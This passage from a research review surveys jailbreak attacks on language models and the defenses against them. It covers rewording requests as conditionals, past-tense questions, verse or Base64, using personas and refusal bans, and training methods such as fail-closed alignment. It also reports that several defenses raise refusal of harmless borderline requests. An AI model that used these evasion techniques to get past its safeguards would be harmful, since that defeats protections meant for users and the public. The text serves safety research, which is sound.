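The rewriter is a small language model with 4 billion parameters. Gong and colleagues first trained it on 64,902 pairs of answers with the same meaning, in which Llama Guard rated one version as more likely to be unsafe. They then trained it further to favor the versions rated more likely to be unsafe. Before D-Judge sends a rewritten answer, another model checks that the original and the rewrite imply each other. If they don't, the rewriter tries again, up to five times.

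D-Judge cut the average attack success rate from 58.3% to 8.6%. Gong and colleagues judged success by the assistant's original answer at the point where the attack ended, so D-Judge couldn't distort the measurement. But they ran all five attacks through a similar score-guided procedure, which is the process D-Judge disrupts.

D-Judge is weaker against attackers who change that process. The most resistant attack succeeded 73.0% of the time without a defense and 17.0% with D-Judge. When the attacking program could continue after a maximum score, it succeeded 30.8% of the time. In another test, with GPT-5.4 as the attacker's judge, D-Judge lowered the success rate only from 65.2% to 34.8%.

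A human attacker may not use an automated judge. If she reads that several suspects remain in chapter ten, she knows she hasn't learned the ending, however dramatic the wording. If the assistant does reveal the ending, D-Judge passes it on, because the defense preserves meaning and blocks nothing. Gong and colleagues also say D-Judge probably won't work against prompts that an attacker has perfected on another model.

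Rewriting also slows responses. The rewriter takes 5.4 milliseconds per token and averages 1.5 attempts in an ordinary conversation, so a 300-token answer would take about 2.4 seconds longer. In conversations with an attacker, it averages 2.5 attempts, which would add about 4 seconds. Scores on a general conversation test fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10, although D-Judge may have misled the judge in that test too. Accuracy at following precise instructions hardly changed.

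The claim that the rewriting preserves meaning also has a pragmatic problem. In one of the paper's examples, the original answer describes how some people infringe copyright and warns of the penalties. The rewritten version tells the user to do it. The facts are much the same, but the speech act has changed from description to instruction. A company might not want its assistant to talk to ordinary customers like this.

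Gong and colleagues also tried a version that makes answers sound less harmful. It would avoid this problem, and it lowered the success rate of the most resistant attack from 73.0% to 34.8%.

Attacks can succeed much less often on newer models, even without an added defense. One attack succeeded on 73.0% of requests to GPT-4o but only 11.0% of requests to GPT-5.4, which D-Judge lowered to 2.6%. The improvement isn't universal, though, as the same attack still succeeded on 60.4% of requests to Gemini 3 Flash without a defense.

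### Checking who is asking

Verification, which Anthropic already uses for professional biology, adds evidence that an impostor can't produce by copying a sentence.

AI companies also use it widely for cybersecurity. The safeguards on Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work. The company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals, with classifiers that block less.

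OpenAI has taken a similar approach. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that the company introduced two tiers for defensive security work in August 2026. In *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, Shao (2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited the November release of GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers because of concerns that the model could greatly increase cyberattacks in the wrong hands. In biology, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced access for vetted developers and US government partners in May.

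Developers can limit the help that approved users get. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope that researchers set. For example, a tester with permission to examine one company's servers shouldn't get help with another's. This protects against some misuse by approved users, but they can still falsely claim authority over other systems if the only evidence of permission is what they type.

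*BioTIER* (2026), a test of how models handle biological requests, proposes dividing dangerous knowledge by who should receive it. Models would refuse the most dangerous category to almost everyone, give another to verified scientists whose institutions supervise them, and leave the rest open. It also notes that people can share or fake credentials, that institutions differ in how well they supervise, and that verifying someone's identity doesn't establish their intent.

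An account's history could give some evidence of intent. A user who has spent months editing the publisher's catalog is more likely to be an editor than someone who opened an account this morning and asked for the endings of 40 novels. But new customers have no history, attackers can open new accounts or steal old ones, and keeping long records reduces users' privacy. History is probably more useful for deciding which accounts a person should review than for automatically refusing a single request.

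### Withholding only the dangerous detail

Sometimes the assistant doesn't need to know who is asking, because it can help with the stated purpose and leave out the protected information. For example, if a reader claims to be a mystery novel's editor and asks for back cover text, the assistant can write it without revealing the murderer. This is a good answer whether or not she is the editor, since a back cover shouldn't give away the ending anyway.

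*Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of how models respond to requests to evade unjust rules, gives a useful test for which details to withhold. It counts knowledge as dangerous if someone could take it from a helpful answer and use it to cause serious harm in a completely different situation. A fictional or professional framing doesn't make such knowledge safer, because the user can discard the framing and keep the information.

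The weighted success rate in the Four-Checkpoint study penalizes this kind of answer. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a police-training framing and explained how investigators recognize misinformation campaigns, but did not give complete operational details. The judge graded the answer 1, a partial leak. The answer is a failure only if the details it included would help an attacker, which the grade doesn't measure.

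Even with partial help, an attacker may assemble the missing detail over several turns from answers that were each acceptable. Partial help also fails some legitimate users, who need exactly the part that the assistant withholds. For example, an editor checking the last chapter for mistakes has to discuss the murderer, so the assistant has to rely on her login, even though it can't rule out that she has lent it to a friend.

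## Why can a change of grammar or style stop a model from refusing?

Rewording the order "Reveal the ending" as the question "How did the novel end?" changes only the form of the sentence, without adding a lie or disguising a word. Changes this small have stopped many models from refusing harmful requests.

### Questions about the past

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo reword 100 harmful requests as past-tense questions. With 20 rewordings of each request, GPT-4o gave at least one harmful answer for 88% of the requests, compared with 1% for the original wording. The extra attempts account for part of the gap, but a single rewording succeeded 57% of the time. Future-tense questions succeeded less often than past-tense ones on all eight models in the main test, but more often than the original wording.

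The separate input filter on OpenAI's o1 models had the same weakness. It blocked 78% of present-tense requests but only 27% of past-tense ones.

These models are now old, and the experiment changed the requests' mood as well as their tense, turning commands into past-tense questions. The rewording may also have changed what counts as a good answer. A question about how people once did something can be a history question, and some of the honest answer may be harmless. On the o1 models, Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed that many of the "successful" answers were generic or left out details an attacker would need.

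In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) found a similar pattern in GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. They wrote 60 harmful requests in English and Hausa and placed each in several time frames. The models answered safely 40.0% of the time when requests were framed in the present, 15.6% in the past and 57.2% in the future. Each figure comes from 360 answers, so chance can't explain the differences. With present framing, GPT-5.1 was much safer in English (61.7%) than in Hausa (30.0%), but with past framing it was about equally unsafe in both languages.

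However, the study's prompts added phrases such as "5 years ago", and at least one of its "past" examples keeps its verb in the present tense. The study therefore tests references to time more than grammar. It also had no comparison set of harmless history questions, although people have good reasons to ask about some of its topics, such as cheating in exams.

The future tense made models less safe in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's study but safer in Said and Sani's. However, the studies used different baselines. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared future-tense questions with commands, while Said and Sani's example of a present-tense prompt already begins with "How to". The two results could both be right if much of the loss of safety comes from turning a command into a question.

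### Eight forms of one request

In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) separated these changes by having a language model rewrite each of 100 harmful commands in seven other forms. For a request for a novel's ending, three of these would be a statement ("I would like to know the ending"), a noun phrase ("an account of the ending") and a conditional ("If someone wanted to know the ending, what would they need to read?"). The other four were questions in the present, past and future tenses and in the passive voice.

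The study tested 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It sampled ten answers to each prompt, including the commands, and counted an attack as successful if any of the ten was harmful. The conditional had the highest attack success rate on every model. Compared with the command, it raised the rate by 15 percentage points on Tulu 3 70B, the least affected model, and by 71 points on Apertus 8B, the most affected. Turning a command into a question also raised the rate, and putting the question in the past tense raised it further, so mood and tense both matter.

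Larger models were not reliably safer. In three of the eight model families, the gap was wider for the larger model. The guard model's labels matched human labels on 110 of 120 responses. In nine of the ten mismatches, it mislabeled an answer as a refusal, so the true rates of answering may be somewhat higher.

The conditional changes more than grammar, because the team asked for a "hypothetical" version. A reader who asks what someone would do if they wanted to know the ending sets the request in an imagined situation, which is partly a pragmatic change. This can't explain the whole result, since rewriting requests as noun phrases or ordinary questions also weakened refusals.

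### Does the model still recognize the harm?

One explanation would be that an unfamiliar form hides the harm from the model. Klerings and colleagues tested this with a simple probe. For each layer of a model, they averaged the activations over all the tokens in a prompt to get a list of numbers, h. They then calculated

s = cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless),

where the two μ's are the averages for known harmful and harmless prompts, and cos measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. If s, averaged over the layers, is zero or more, the probe labels the prompt harmful.

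The team built the probe from commands alone and applied it to new requests in all eight forms. It was about 70% accurate on every form, while the attack success rate varied widely between forms. The team concludes that the models' internal representation of harm survives the change of grammar, and that something else must stop the models from refusing.

A probe with 70% accuracy is weak support for this, since guessing would be right half the time. The roughly 30% of prompts it got wrong could be the ones that the models answered, in which case the harm signal would have failed on the successful attacks. Checking the probe's accuracy on those attacks alone would settle this. Each test also used only about 60 prompts, so an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about six points, and a modest decline in some forms could go unnoticed.

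The probe may also have learned to detect suspicious words rather than harm. All eight versions of a request share most of their content words, so such a probe would do equally well on all of them. *False Sense of Security* (2025) argues more broadly that probes for malicious input generalize poorly. Even a perfect probe would show only that the activations contain information about harm, which might not affect whether the model refuses.

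### Strengthening the signal for a command

The team's second experiment is better evidence, because they changed the model's activations and measured the effect. Earlier research had found that refusal depends heavily on a single direction in a model's activations. Klerings and colleagues used this direction to measure how strongly a prompt pushes a model toward refusing.

The researchers worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, few of which are active at once. In the early layers, they looked for features that were more active in commands than in conditionals and that would increase the push toward refusal if strengthened. From these, they chose one that an automatic labeling system had linked to imperative verbs and commands.

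Gemma had complied with 97 harmful prompts across the seven other forms, giving one answer per prompt. It refused all 97 when the feature was strengthened. Three features chosen at random, strengthened by the same amount, turned an average of 18% of such answers into refusals. Strengthening similar features in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B produced refusals 97% and 98% of the time, respectively.

Weakening the feature did much less. Gemma had refused all 100 harmful commands, and with the feature suppressed it still refused 77. Only eight of its 23 answers were harmful, and the others avoided the dangerous part of the request.

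So these models don't refuse on the basis of harm alone. Something associated with being given an order also makes them more likely to refuse, and without it some harmful requests don't trigger a refusal. The paper overstates the effect by calling the grammatical signal necessary for refusal, since the unaltered Gemma refused at least 76 of the 100 harmful prompts in every form. An order isn't sufficient either, because three models refused almost none of 60 everyday commands.

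The comparison with random features makes the result look stronger than it is. The team had chosen both the feature and its strength because they increased the push toward refusal, so a high success rate was likely. A better control would use features that increase the push just as much but have nothing to do with grammar. If those features also caused refusals every time, the experiment would provide little evidence about commands in particular.

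The label is also only a rough guide to what the feature detects. The feature might respond to imperative verbs, which would make it grammatical, or to any sign that the user wants something done, which would tie it to speech acts. These two possibilities call for different training examples.

Strengthening the feature would make a poor defense because it also made Gemma refuse between 49% and 66% of the harmless prompts it had previously answered, depending on their form. These prompts resembled harmful ones, but a defense most needs to be accurate on such borderline cases.

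### Where the weakness comes from

Klerings and colleagues attribute the effect to the training data. They examined the last sentence of each user prompt in the public data used to train Olmo 3, Apertus and Tulu 3, and sorted them into commands and questions. Commands made up 59% to 87% of the sentences, depending on the model and the stage of training. Between 96% and 97% of the sentences were in the active voice.

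To test whether this causes the problem, they trained Llama 3.1 8B from its base version, which has had no training as an assistant. They used a tenth of Tulu 3's first-stage data and reduced the share of safety examples from 10% to 1%. One version was trained on no safety examples, one on safety examples written only as commands, and one on safety examples in all eight forms. The table shows how often at least one of ten answers was harmful.

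| Form of the request | No safety examples | Commands only | Mixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 38% | 0% | 23% |
| Statement | 27% | 5% | 7% |
| Conditional | 90% | 85% | 8% |
| Noun phrase | 68% | 56% | 10% |
| Present-tense question | 69% | 38% | 10% |
| Past-tense question | 86% | 58% | 10% |
| Future-tense question | 76% | 40% | 11% |
| Passive question | 76% | 49% | 13% |
| Mean of the eight rows | 66% | 41% | 12% |

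Varied examples clearly helped. The paper reports that the worst-case rate fell from 85% to 8%, but both figures are for the conditional. The repaired model does worst on the plain command, at 23%, so the worst-case rate fell from 85% to 23%.

That 23% is a serious side effect, because an attacker would try a plain command first, and the model trained only on commands had refused every one. Klerings and colleagues suggest that this happened because the mixed version contained fewer safety examples phrased as commands, and because most of the other training data still taught the model to obey commands. Adding the new forms without removing any commands might avoid the problem, but they didn't try this.

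The safety examples also covered all eight forms used in the test prompts, and the same language model wrote the variations for both. The requests themselves came from different collections, so the repair did carry over to new topics. It is unknown whether it would carry over to a form left out of the training, which an attacker could choose to use.

The repaired model scored about as well as the others on tests of knowledge, mathematics, common sense and following instructions. The paper gives no benign refusal rate for it, which is a large gap. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion repaired GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2024, they measured this cost. They mixed past-tense requests, each paired with a refusal, into ordinary conversations:

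| Refusal examples in the training mix | Past-tense attack success | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Stopping the attack completely meant refusing about seven times as many borderline harmless requests. The smallest dose gave a better trade-off. These tests used requests that weren't in the training data, but their grammatical form was again the same as in training.

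The first column of the earlier table shows that even with no safety examples, the model gave harmful answers to 38% of commands and 90% of conditionals. Adding safety examples written as commands widened this gap from 52 percentage points to 85. Uneven safety training therefore makes the weakness worse, but something else, perhaps in the original web text or the ordinary instructions, seems to start it.

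### Forms that models learn to answer

In a related experiment, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025, *When Style Breaks Safety*) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions that either all asked for a list or all asked for a poem. The model then became more likely to comply with harmful requests for the same kind of output.

This looks like the reverse of the result for commands, the most common form in training and the one that models refused best. The two results are consistent if a model learns which kind of answer usually follows each form. Requests for lists came only with helpful answers, so they became a sign that the model should help. Commands came with both helpful answers and refusals. When Klerings and colleagues spread the refusals over eight forms, fewer of them followed commands, and the model obeyed harmful commands more often.

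*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) also found that attaching sentence patterns from harmless training data to harmful requests made the model refuse less often. Patterns from step-by-step reasoning tasks had a larger effect than patterns from mathematics.

Xiao and colleagues propose a defense, SafeStyle, that adds a small number of safety examples in the same styles as the new training data. For example, a company that trains an assistant to write poems would also train it to refuse harmful requests for poems. They report that SafeStyle preserved safety better than five other methods on three models. The company has to know the styles in advance, which is easier when it is choosing its own training data than when it is trying to anticipate attackers.

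Their evidence from existing models is less clear. They removed phrases such as "create a list of" from 2,134 harmful requests, and 32 of 36 models then gave fewer harmful answers. But removing the phrase can also remove the request. For example, "the suspects in the novel" doesn't ask for anything, so a model has less to comply with. The effect also appeared in a second test with artificial style phrases, which weakens this objection but doesn't rule it out for the main result.

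### Harmful requests in verse

Poetry changes many features of a prompt at once. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) converted 1,200 harmful prompts into verse and tested both versions on 25 models. The average attack success rate rose from 8.1% in prose to 43.1% in verse.

The increase varied widely between companies. DeepSeek's models went from 9.9% to 72.0% and Google's from 8.9% to 65.8%, but OpenAI's went only from 1.8% to 8.7% and Anthropic's from 2.1% to 5.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded slightly more safely to verse. So language models don't inevitably have this weakness, although the study can't show whether training or some extra safeguard protected the more resistant models.

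In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), an overlapping team tried to find out which part of a poem matters. The one model they used, Qwen3-14B, gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the prompts in prose and 46.9% in verse. They divided poetic technique into sound, vocabulary, sentence structure, rhyme, meter, layout and imagery. Then, in 30 pairs of prompts, they removed techniques from successful poems and added them to prose the model had refused.

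No single technique determined whether the model refused. Adding or removing one changed the outcome in about 16% of cases on average, either toward refusal or away from it. Removing rhyme made the model refuse five of the 30 poems, and adding rhyme made seven of the 30 prose prompts succeed. In all seven, the writer had to replace an explicit word with a milder one to make the rhyme, and the researchers identified that replacement as the cause.

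Sorokoletova and colleagues therefore tested vocabulary directly. Outcomes changed consistently when they put the explicit terms from the prose into the poems and when they removed those terms from the prose, but not when they substituted moderately neutral words. They conclude that these attacks combine an irregular style with milder vocabulary, which together avoid the words that safety training taught the model to refuse.

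The finding about vocabulary is plausible and agrees with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's observation that past-tense questions worked least well on topics with conspicuous words, such as harassment. But the ablation is small, and it lacked a control in which the researchers reworded the prompts but kept the poetic techniques. Any rewording might change the outcome in some borderline cases, so it's hard to tell how much of the 16% is due to poetry.

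The conversion into verse also changed more than style. The rewriting model was instructed to mask the original request and to ask for practical guidance, so some poems may have contained a more practical request than the prose they replaced. The gap between 10.4% and 46.9% therefore combines the effects of verse, disguise and a possibly different request.

The team also examined Qwen's attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token as it generates text. A classifier using these weights distinguished verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy, but predicted whether an answer would be harmful with only about 66% accuracy. The model evidently processes verse differently from prose, which is expected because the poems were more than three times as long and had different punctuation. A defense that only detected poems would have to refuse many harmless ones.

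### Eleven tones of writing

*Say It Differently*, the source of the rewriting defense discussed earlier, studies tone. It used GPT-4.1 to rewrite harmful requests in 11 styles, including fearful, curious, polite, flattering and threatening. The next table averages the results for 16 models on three collections of requests.

| Collection | Original wording | Styled rewrites | Range for single styles | After neutral rewriting |
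|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 10% | 36% | 2–14% | 11% |
| MultiJail | 5% | 29% | 3–7% | 8% |
| JailbreakHub | 32% | 49% | 10–13% | 6% |

The second and third columns are consistent only if a styled request counts as successful when any of its 11 versions works. The original wording got one try, so most of the apparent effect of style may come from having 11 attempts. On HarmBench, a request in a typical single style was less likely to succeed than the original. Only the curious, fearful and compassionate styles did better than the original, and the angry, scolding and threatening styles did much worse.

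Models still give more help to a writer who sounds frightened or caring than to one who sounds hostile, as people do. Training a model to ignore fear altogether would be a mistake, because a frightened person may need an answer quickly.

On HarmBench and MultiJail, the neutral rewriting returned the success rate to roughly that of the original wording, as expected if the rewriter removes only tone. On JailbreakHub, the rate fell to 6%, compared with 32% for the original wording. JailbreakHub collects jailbreaks that people shared online. Many of them use roles and stories, which the rewriter presumably removed along with the tone.

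The paper doesn't report how the rewriter affects harmless messages. For example, a neutral version of an anxious medical question might leave out the reason for the anxiety. The paper also doesn't report what happens when attackers know about the rewriter.

### Is style one level or several?

In these studies, "style" covers several linguistic levels. A past-tense question differs from a command in its morphosyntax. Rewriting a request as a poem can also change its vocabulary and literal meaning. A fearful tone is mostly pragmatic, since it gives the assistant a reason to help. Asking for a list adds an instruction about the answer without changing the rest of the request.

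Under the rule for choosing a level, poems can fall at different levels. If restoring the explicit words makes the assistant refuse, the attack was lexical, even if the message still rhymes. The ablation suggests that many poems are lexical attacks, but those that hide the whole request in a metaphor are semantic.

The newest large benchmark of "style" mixes even more linguistic levels. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) tested 31 models on harmful requests rewritten as, for example, theological debates, bureaucratic documents and streams of consciousness. The original requests succeeded 3.8% of the time, and the rewritten ones between 37% and 65%, depending on the type of rewrite. Anthropic's models resisted best, with rewritten requests succeeding 16.7% of the time overall.

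Galisai and colleagues call this a lack of stylistic robustness. But every rewritten prompt also gave the model a scholarly task, such as interpreting the text or settling the debate, and completing that task produced the harmful content. Suppose a reader puts her question about the murderer into an old sermon and asks the assistant to explain the sermon's hidden meaning. Modernizing the vocabulary would remove the style but leave the task. The benchmark doesn't test the task in plain language or the style without a task, so a developer can't tell from its results whether to add old-fashioned prose to the safety training or to teach the model to refuse harmful interpretation tasks.

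## How far does safety training carry over from one level to another?

A developer can't show a model every version of a harmful request during training, so the refusals it learns have to carry over to versions it hasn't seen. They carried over badly between grammatical forms in work by Klerings and colleagues, whose model was trained to refuse commands but still answered most requests phrased as conditionals. Experiments with ciphers, false roles and optimized suffixes are more encouraging, although the training method seems to matter a great deal.

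### Two explanations from 2023

The 30 attack methods that Rao and colleagues re-sorted come from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two reasons why safety training fails.

Mismatched generalization occurs when a model understands a kind of input that its safety training never covered. Models learn from web text, which is far more varied than the examples developers use to teach refusal. If a reader encodes a request for the novel's ending in Base64, the assistant may have learned to decode it without being trained to refuse requests in that form.

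Competing objectives arise because developers train models to follow instructions and continue text plausibly, as well as to refuse harmful requests. A prompt can make these goals conflict. For example, if a user asks the assistant to play a character who answers everything, the assistant has to break character to refuse.

Wei and colleagues tested the attacks on 32 harmful requests, drawn from the companies' own safety testing, and labeled the answers by hand. These are some of the attack success rates:

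| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0% |
| Digits for letters | 9% | 0% |
| Question in Base64 | 9% | 0% |
| Question and answer in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
| Unrelated extra tasks | 44% | 47% |
| Ban on the usual forms of refusal | 25% | 16% |
| Popular persona | 75% | 0% |
| Three techniques combined | 56% | 66% |

Control experiments support the idea of competing objectives. Reversing the rules that ban refusals cut the jailbreak's success rate on GPT-4 from 25% to zero, so the content of the rules mattered, not just the presence of a list. The evidence on ciphers is weaker. Wei and colleagues say that encoding the question matters more than encoding the answer, but on GPT-4 encoding only the question worked on three requests and encoding only the answer worked on two.

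The older GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer than GPT-4 against Base64 attacks because it couldn't read the encoding. Its answers were harmful 3% of the time and unclear 91% of the time. GPT-4 had learned to decode Base64 but not to refuse harmful requests written in it, and Wei and colleagues expected larger models to have more abilities that safety training doesn't cover.

Mismatched generalization fits attacks that change the form of a request but not what it asks for, such as ciphers, translation and some changes of grammar. Competing objectives better fits semantic and pragmatic attacks, such as orders never to refuse, role-play and claims of a research purpose. The match is loose, though. Wei and colleagues attribute attacks that add unrelated tasks to mismatched generalization, even though these attacks are semantic under the rule for choosing a level.

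Role-play may also involve both failures. Claude v1.3 resisted the popular persona completely, and Wei and colleagues point to evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. If more training of the same kind can stop an attack, the problem was at least partly missing coverage. This weakens their argument that competing objectives are built into the training method, which rewards refusal but penalizes the model for moving too far from its earlier behavior. But Claude also refused a harmless control request when it was placed in the role-play prompts, so it may have learned to refuse the format.

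Claude's results are also an early test of whether safety training carries over between levels. Its resistance to personas did not protect it from encoded requests or extra tasks. Wei and colleagues had to infer how Anthropic trained the model, so this was not a controlled experiment and the evidence is only suggestive. In 2025, Peláez-González and colleagues still called the two explanations a prominent hypothesis and considered the reasons for particular failures poorly understood.

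### The same attacks on newer models

Disguised spelling no longer helps much against leading models. In the Four-Checkpoint study, it worked about as rarely as plain requests. The study did not test full ciphers separately, and a code that a model has only just learned to read could still work against that model.

The evidence on rarely used languages conflicts. Nguyen and colleagues found that translated requests almost never succeeded on three open models when scored by their strictest judge. But Said and Sani found GPT-5.1 much less safe in Hausa than in English when requests were about the present. A low success rate is weak evidence that refusals carried over if it comes from the model's poor grasp of the language, as *IndicSafeEval* often found.

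Famous persona prompts mostly fail now, and most of the models that Pratap and colleagues audited refused every prompt in their collection. New framings, such as the respectable reasons given for requests in the Four-Checkpoint study, succeed much more often. Training on famous prompts may have produced refusals that carry over only partly to new framings.

### Training against internal changes

One response is to add more attacks to the training data. This is the simplest form of adversarial training, in which developers attack a model and teach it to resist. Generating the attacks takes a lot of computation, and the model may learn to resist only those types. Newer methods interfere with the model's internal activations instead. These changes don't involve spelling, grammar or story, so in principle the training isn't tied to any linguistic level.

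Coalson and Hong (2026) compared five training methods in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. Two of them, CAT and LAT, search for small internal changes that push the model toward a harmful answer, then train it to resist them. CAT changes the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens as they enter the model, while LAT changes activations in later layers. Augmented refusal training works on text, teaching the model to break off and refuse after a harmful answer has begun.

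The other two build on the single direction linked to refusal, which Klerings and colleagues also used. A simple estimate of it is

r = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts.

Removing a direction like this from the activations of four models made them answer many plain harmful requests. DeepRefusal trains the model to refuse even when the direction is removed at random layers and tokens.

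Coalson and Hong's own method, fail-closed alignment, makes the model learn several ways to refuse. They compare ordinary refusal to a safety system that fails open, so that one fault leaves it unprotected. Their training has four steps:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Remove that direction and all those found earlier, at every layer and token.
3. Train the model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests without them, while keeping its answers to 4,700 harmless prompts close to the original model's.
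4. Repeat, for ten rounds in all.

The second step replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − QQᵀh,

where the columns of Q are perpendicular directions of length one that together span all the directions found so far. The model can't return to an old way of refusing, so it has to develop a new one. On Gemma 2 2B, the average success rate of four attacks fell from 54.8% to 1.2% over seven rounds. A version that removed only the newest direction in each round had a success rate about five times as high.

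The next table averages the results over five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters:

| Training | GCG suffix | AutoDAN | PAIR | Human-written | Persuasion | Reversed word order | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.2% | 38.5% | 23.9% | 20.2% | 4.2% | 39.4% | 7.6% |
| Augmented refusal | 17.3% | 12.9% | 12.1% | 6.6% | 1.2% | 16.5% | 41.2% |
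| CAT | 6.0% | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 53.6% |
| LAT | 2.0% | 0.1% | 9.3% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38.8% |
| DeepRefusal | 6.3% | 1.2% | 10.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 40.4% |
| Fail-closed | 1.7% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 5.0% | 20.4% |

AutoDAN evolves fluent prompts, usually with a role or story. It works mainly at the pragmatic level, like PAIR, the human-written prompts and the persuasive prompts. Reversed word order works more like a cipher, because the model has to restore the text before it can process the request.

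Fail-closed training used none of these six attacks, yet it made all six less successful. This is good evidence that training on internal changes can protect several linguistic levels at once. The team reran GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR against every defended model instead of reusing old prompts, which makes those three results more convincing.

The protection was still uneven. PAIR remained the most successful attack against CAT, LAT and DeepRefusal, perhaps because it can keep rewording a request until something works. Fail-closed alignment did best against PAIR, but on one model, Gemma 2 9B, reversing the word order still succeeded 21.5% of the time. LAT stopped that attack completely on the same model. Overall, the two methods had similar attack success rates, 1.6% and 2.1%, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051).

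One model also skews the row for augmented refusal training. The method lowered the average success rate only from 47.5% to 39.6% on Gemma 2 9B, while the average after training was 4.0% on the other four models.

### How much of the protection is extra caution?

All five methods made the models refuse more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Coalson and Hong's fail-closed models refused 20.4% of these borderline requests, up from 7.6% before the training. Llama 2's refusal rate on them rose from 28% to 54%. Coalson and Hong emphasize that their models complied with 88.5% of benign prompts, but this figure averages borderline requests with ordinary ones, which almost every model answers.

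The comparison may also make fail-closed alignment look better than it is, because its training data included 200 harmless prompts from XSTest, the collection that supplied the 50 borderline test prompts. The test prompts were different from the training prompts, but they were the same kind of question.

A further experiment on Gemma 2 2B varied how much weight the training put on preserving helpful answers. With no weight, the model complied with 40.8% of benign prompts, and the four attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time on average. With the most weight, it complied with 94.5%, and the attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time. Indiscriminate refusal therefore explains little of the drop in attack success from 54.8%.

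### Training on one kind of attack and testing on others

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) provides the most direct test of carry-over. Its defense selects a few attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, and learns how much to strengthen or weaken each one. The paper compares versions trained only on plain harmful requests, only on human-written jailbreaks, or only on GCG suffixes with a version trained on all three.

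| Harmful training examples | Attacks rejected | Harmless requests passed | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests only | 96.4% | 98.5% | 10.3% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.3% | 97.0% | 11.1% |
| GCG suffixes only | 97.2% | 98.0% | 11.4% |
| All three | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% |

Training on plain requests worked about as well as training on all three. The version trained on human-written jailbreaks refused slightly more attacks but also slightly more harmless requests, so it may just have been more likely to refuse any request.

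These averages include the type of attack each version trained on, which makes carry-over look somewhat better than it was. But the effect can't be very large if the three types count equally. Even if all the failures of the plain-request version came from one type of attack, it would still have rejected about 89% of attacks of that type.

This result seems to contradict the grammar experiment, probably because the starting points differed. Klerings and colleagues trained a model that had never learned to be an assistant, whereas adjusting a few attention heads presumably strengthens refusals that a model already has. Plain requests may be enough to strengthen a general tendency to refuse but not to create one. The three types in the *AttentionSwitch* test also don't isolate grammar, ciphers or rare languages, where carry-over could be worse.

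Combined attacks are another hard case. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that techniques a model resists separately can succeed together, because the combination falls outside what safety training covered. The figures from Wei and colleagues partly support this. The combined attack in the earlier table joins an encoded request, a ban on refusals and a required opening for the answer. Separately, these techniques succeeded 38%, 16% and 0% of the time on Claude v1.3. If separate attempts were independent, at least one would work on 48% of requests, but the combination worked on 66%. On GPT-4, the combination worked on 56% of requests, no better than the 61% expected from separate attempts.

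### Circuit breakers and written policies

Circuit breakers act on a model's internal representation of harmful content. Training shifts the activations that accompany such content toward ones that produce nonsense, while keeping activations on harmless text close to their original values. If the model began to form a harmful answer, its output would become incoherent, whether the request came as a cipher or a story.

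In principle, circuit breaking shares an output classifier's advantage and its inability to tell the editor from an impostor. Coalson and Hong used the harmful requests from the circuit-breaker training data but left the method out of their main comparison, so their results don't show how it ranks against the others.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment method works through the model's written reasoning. Developers first give a model a safety policy and have it reason about requests. They then train it to produce the same kind of reasoning without the policy. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that a grader with access to the policy approves.

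A model that reasons before answering will often restate the request in ordinary words, which could undo a cipher, an odd tense or poetic phrasing before the model decides whether to refuse. This would be a kind of canonicalization that relies on the model's full understanding. Reasoning should help less against false claims of authority, because the model can't verify who is typing by reciting a policy.

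OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that reasoning helps models resist attempts to bypass safety rules. But its jailbreak tests measure the combined effect of all the model's training, so they can't show how much reasoning contributed or at which linguistic levels.

### Attackers held out of training

OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra's training carried over to new attackers. It tested the model alone, with separate safeguards such as classifiers switched off. One test used a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, half of which came from an attacking program that had supplied no training data. In another, adaptive attackers revised their approach over several turns. OpenAI had kept all of these attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from the ones it used there.

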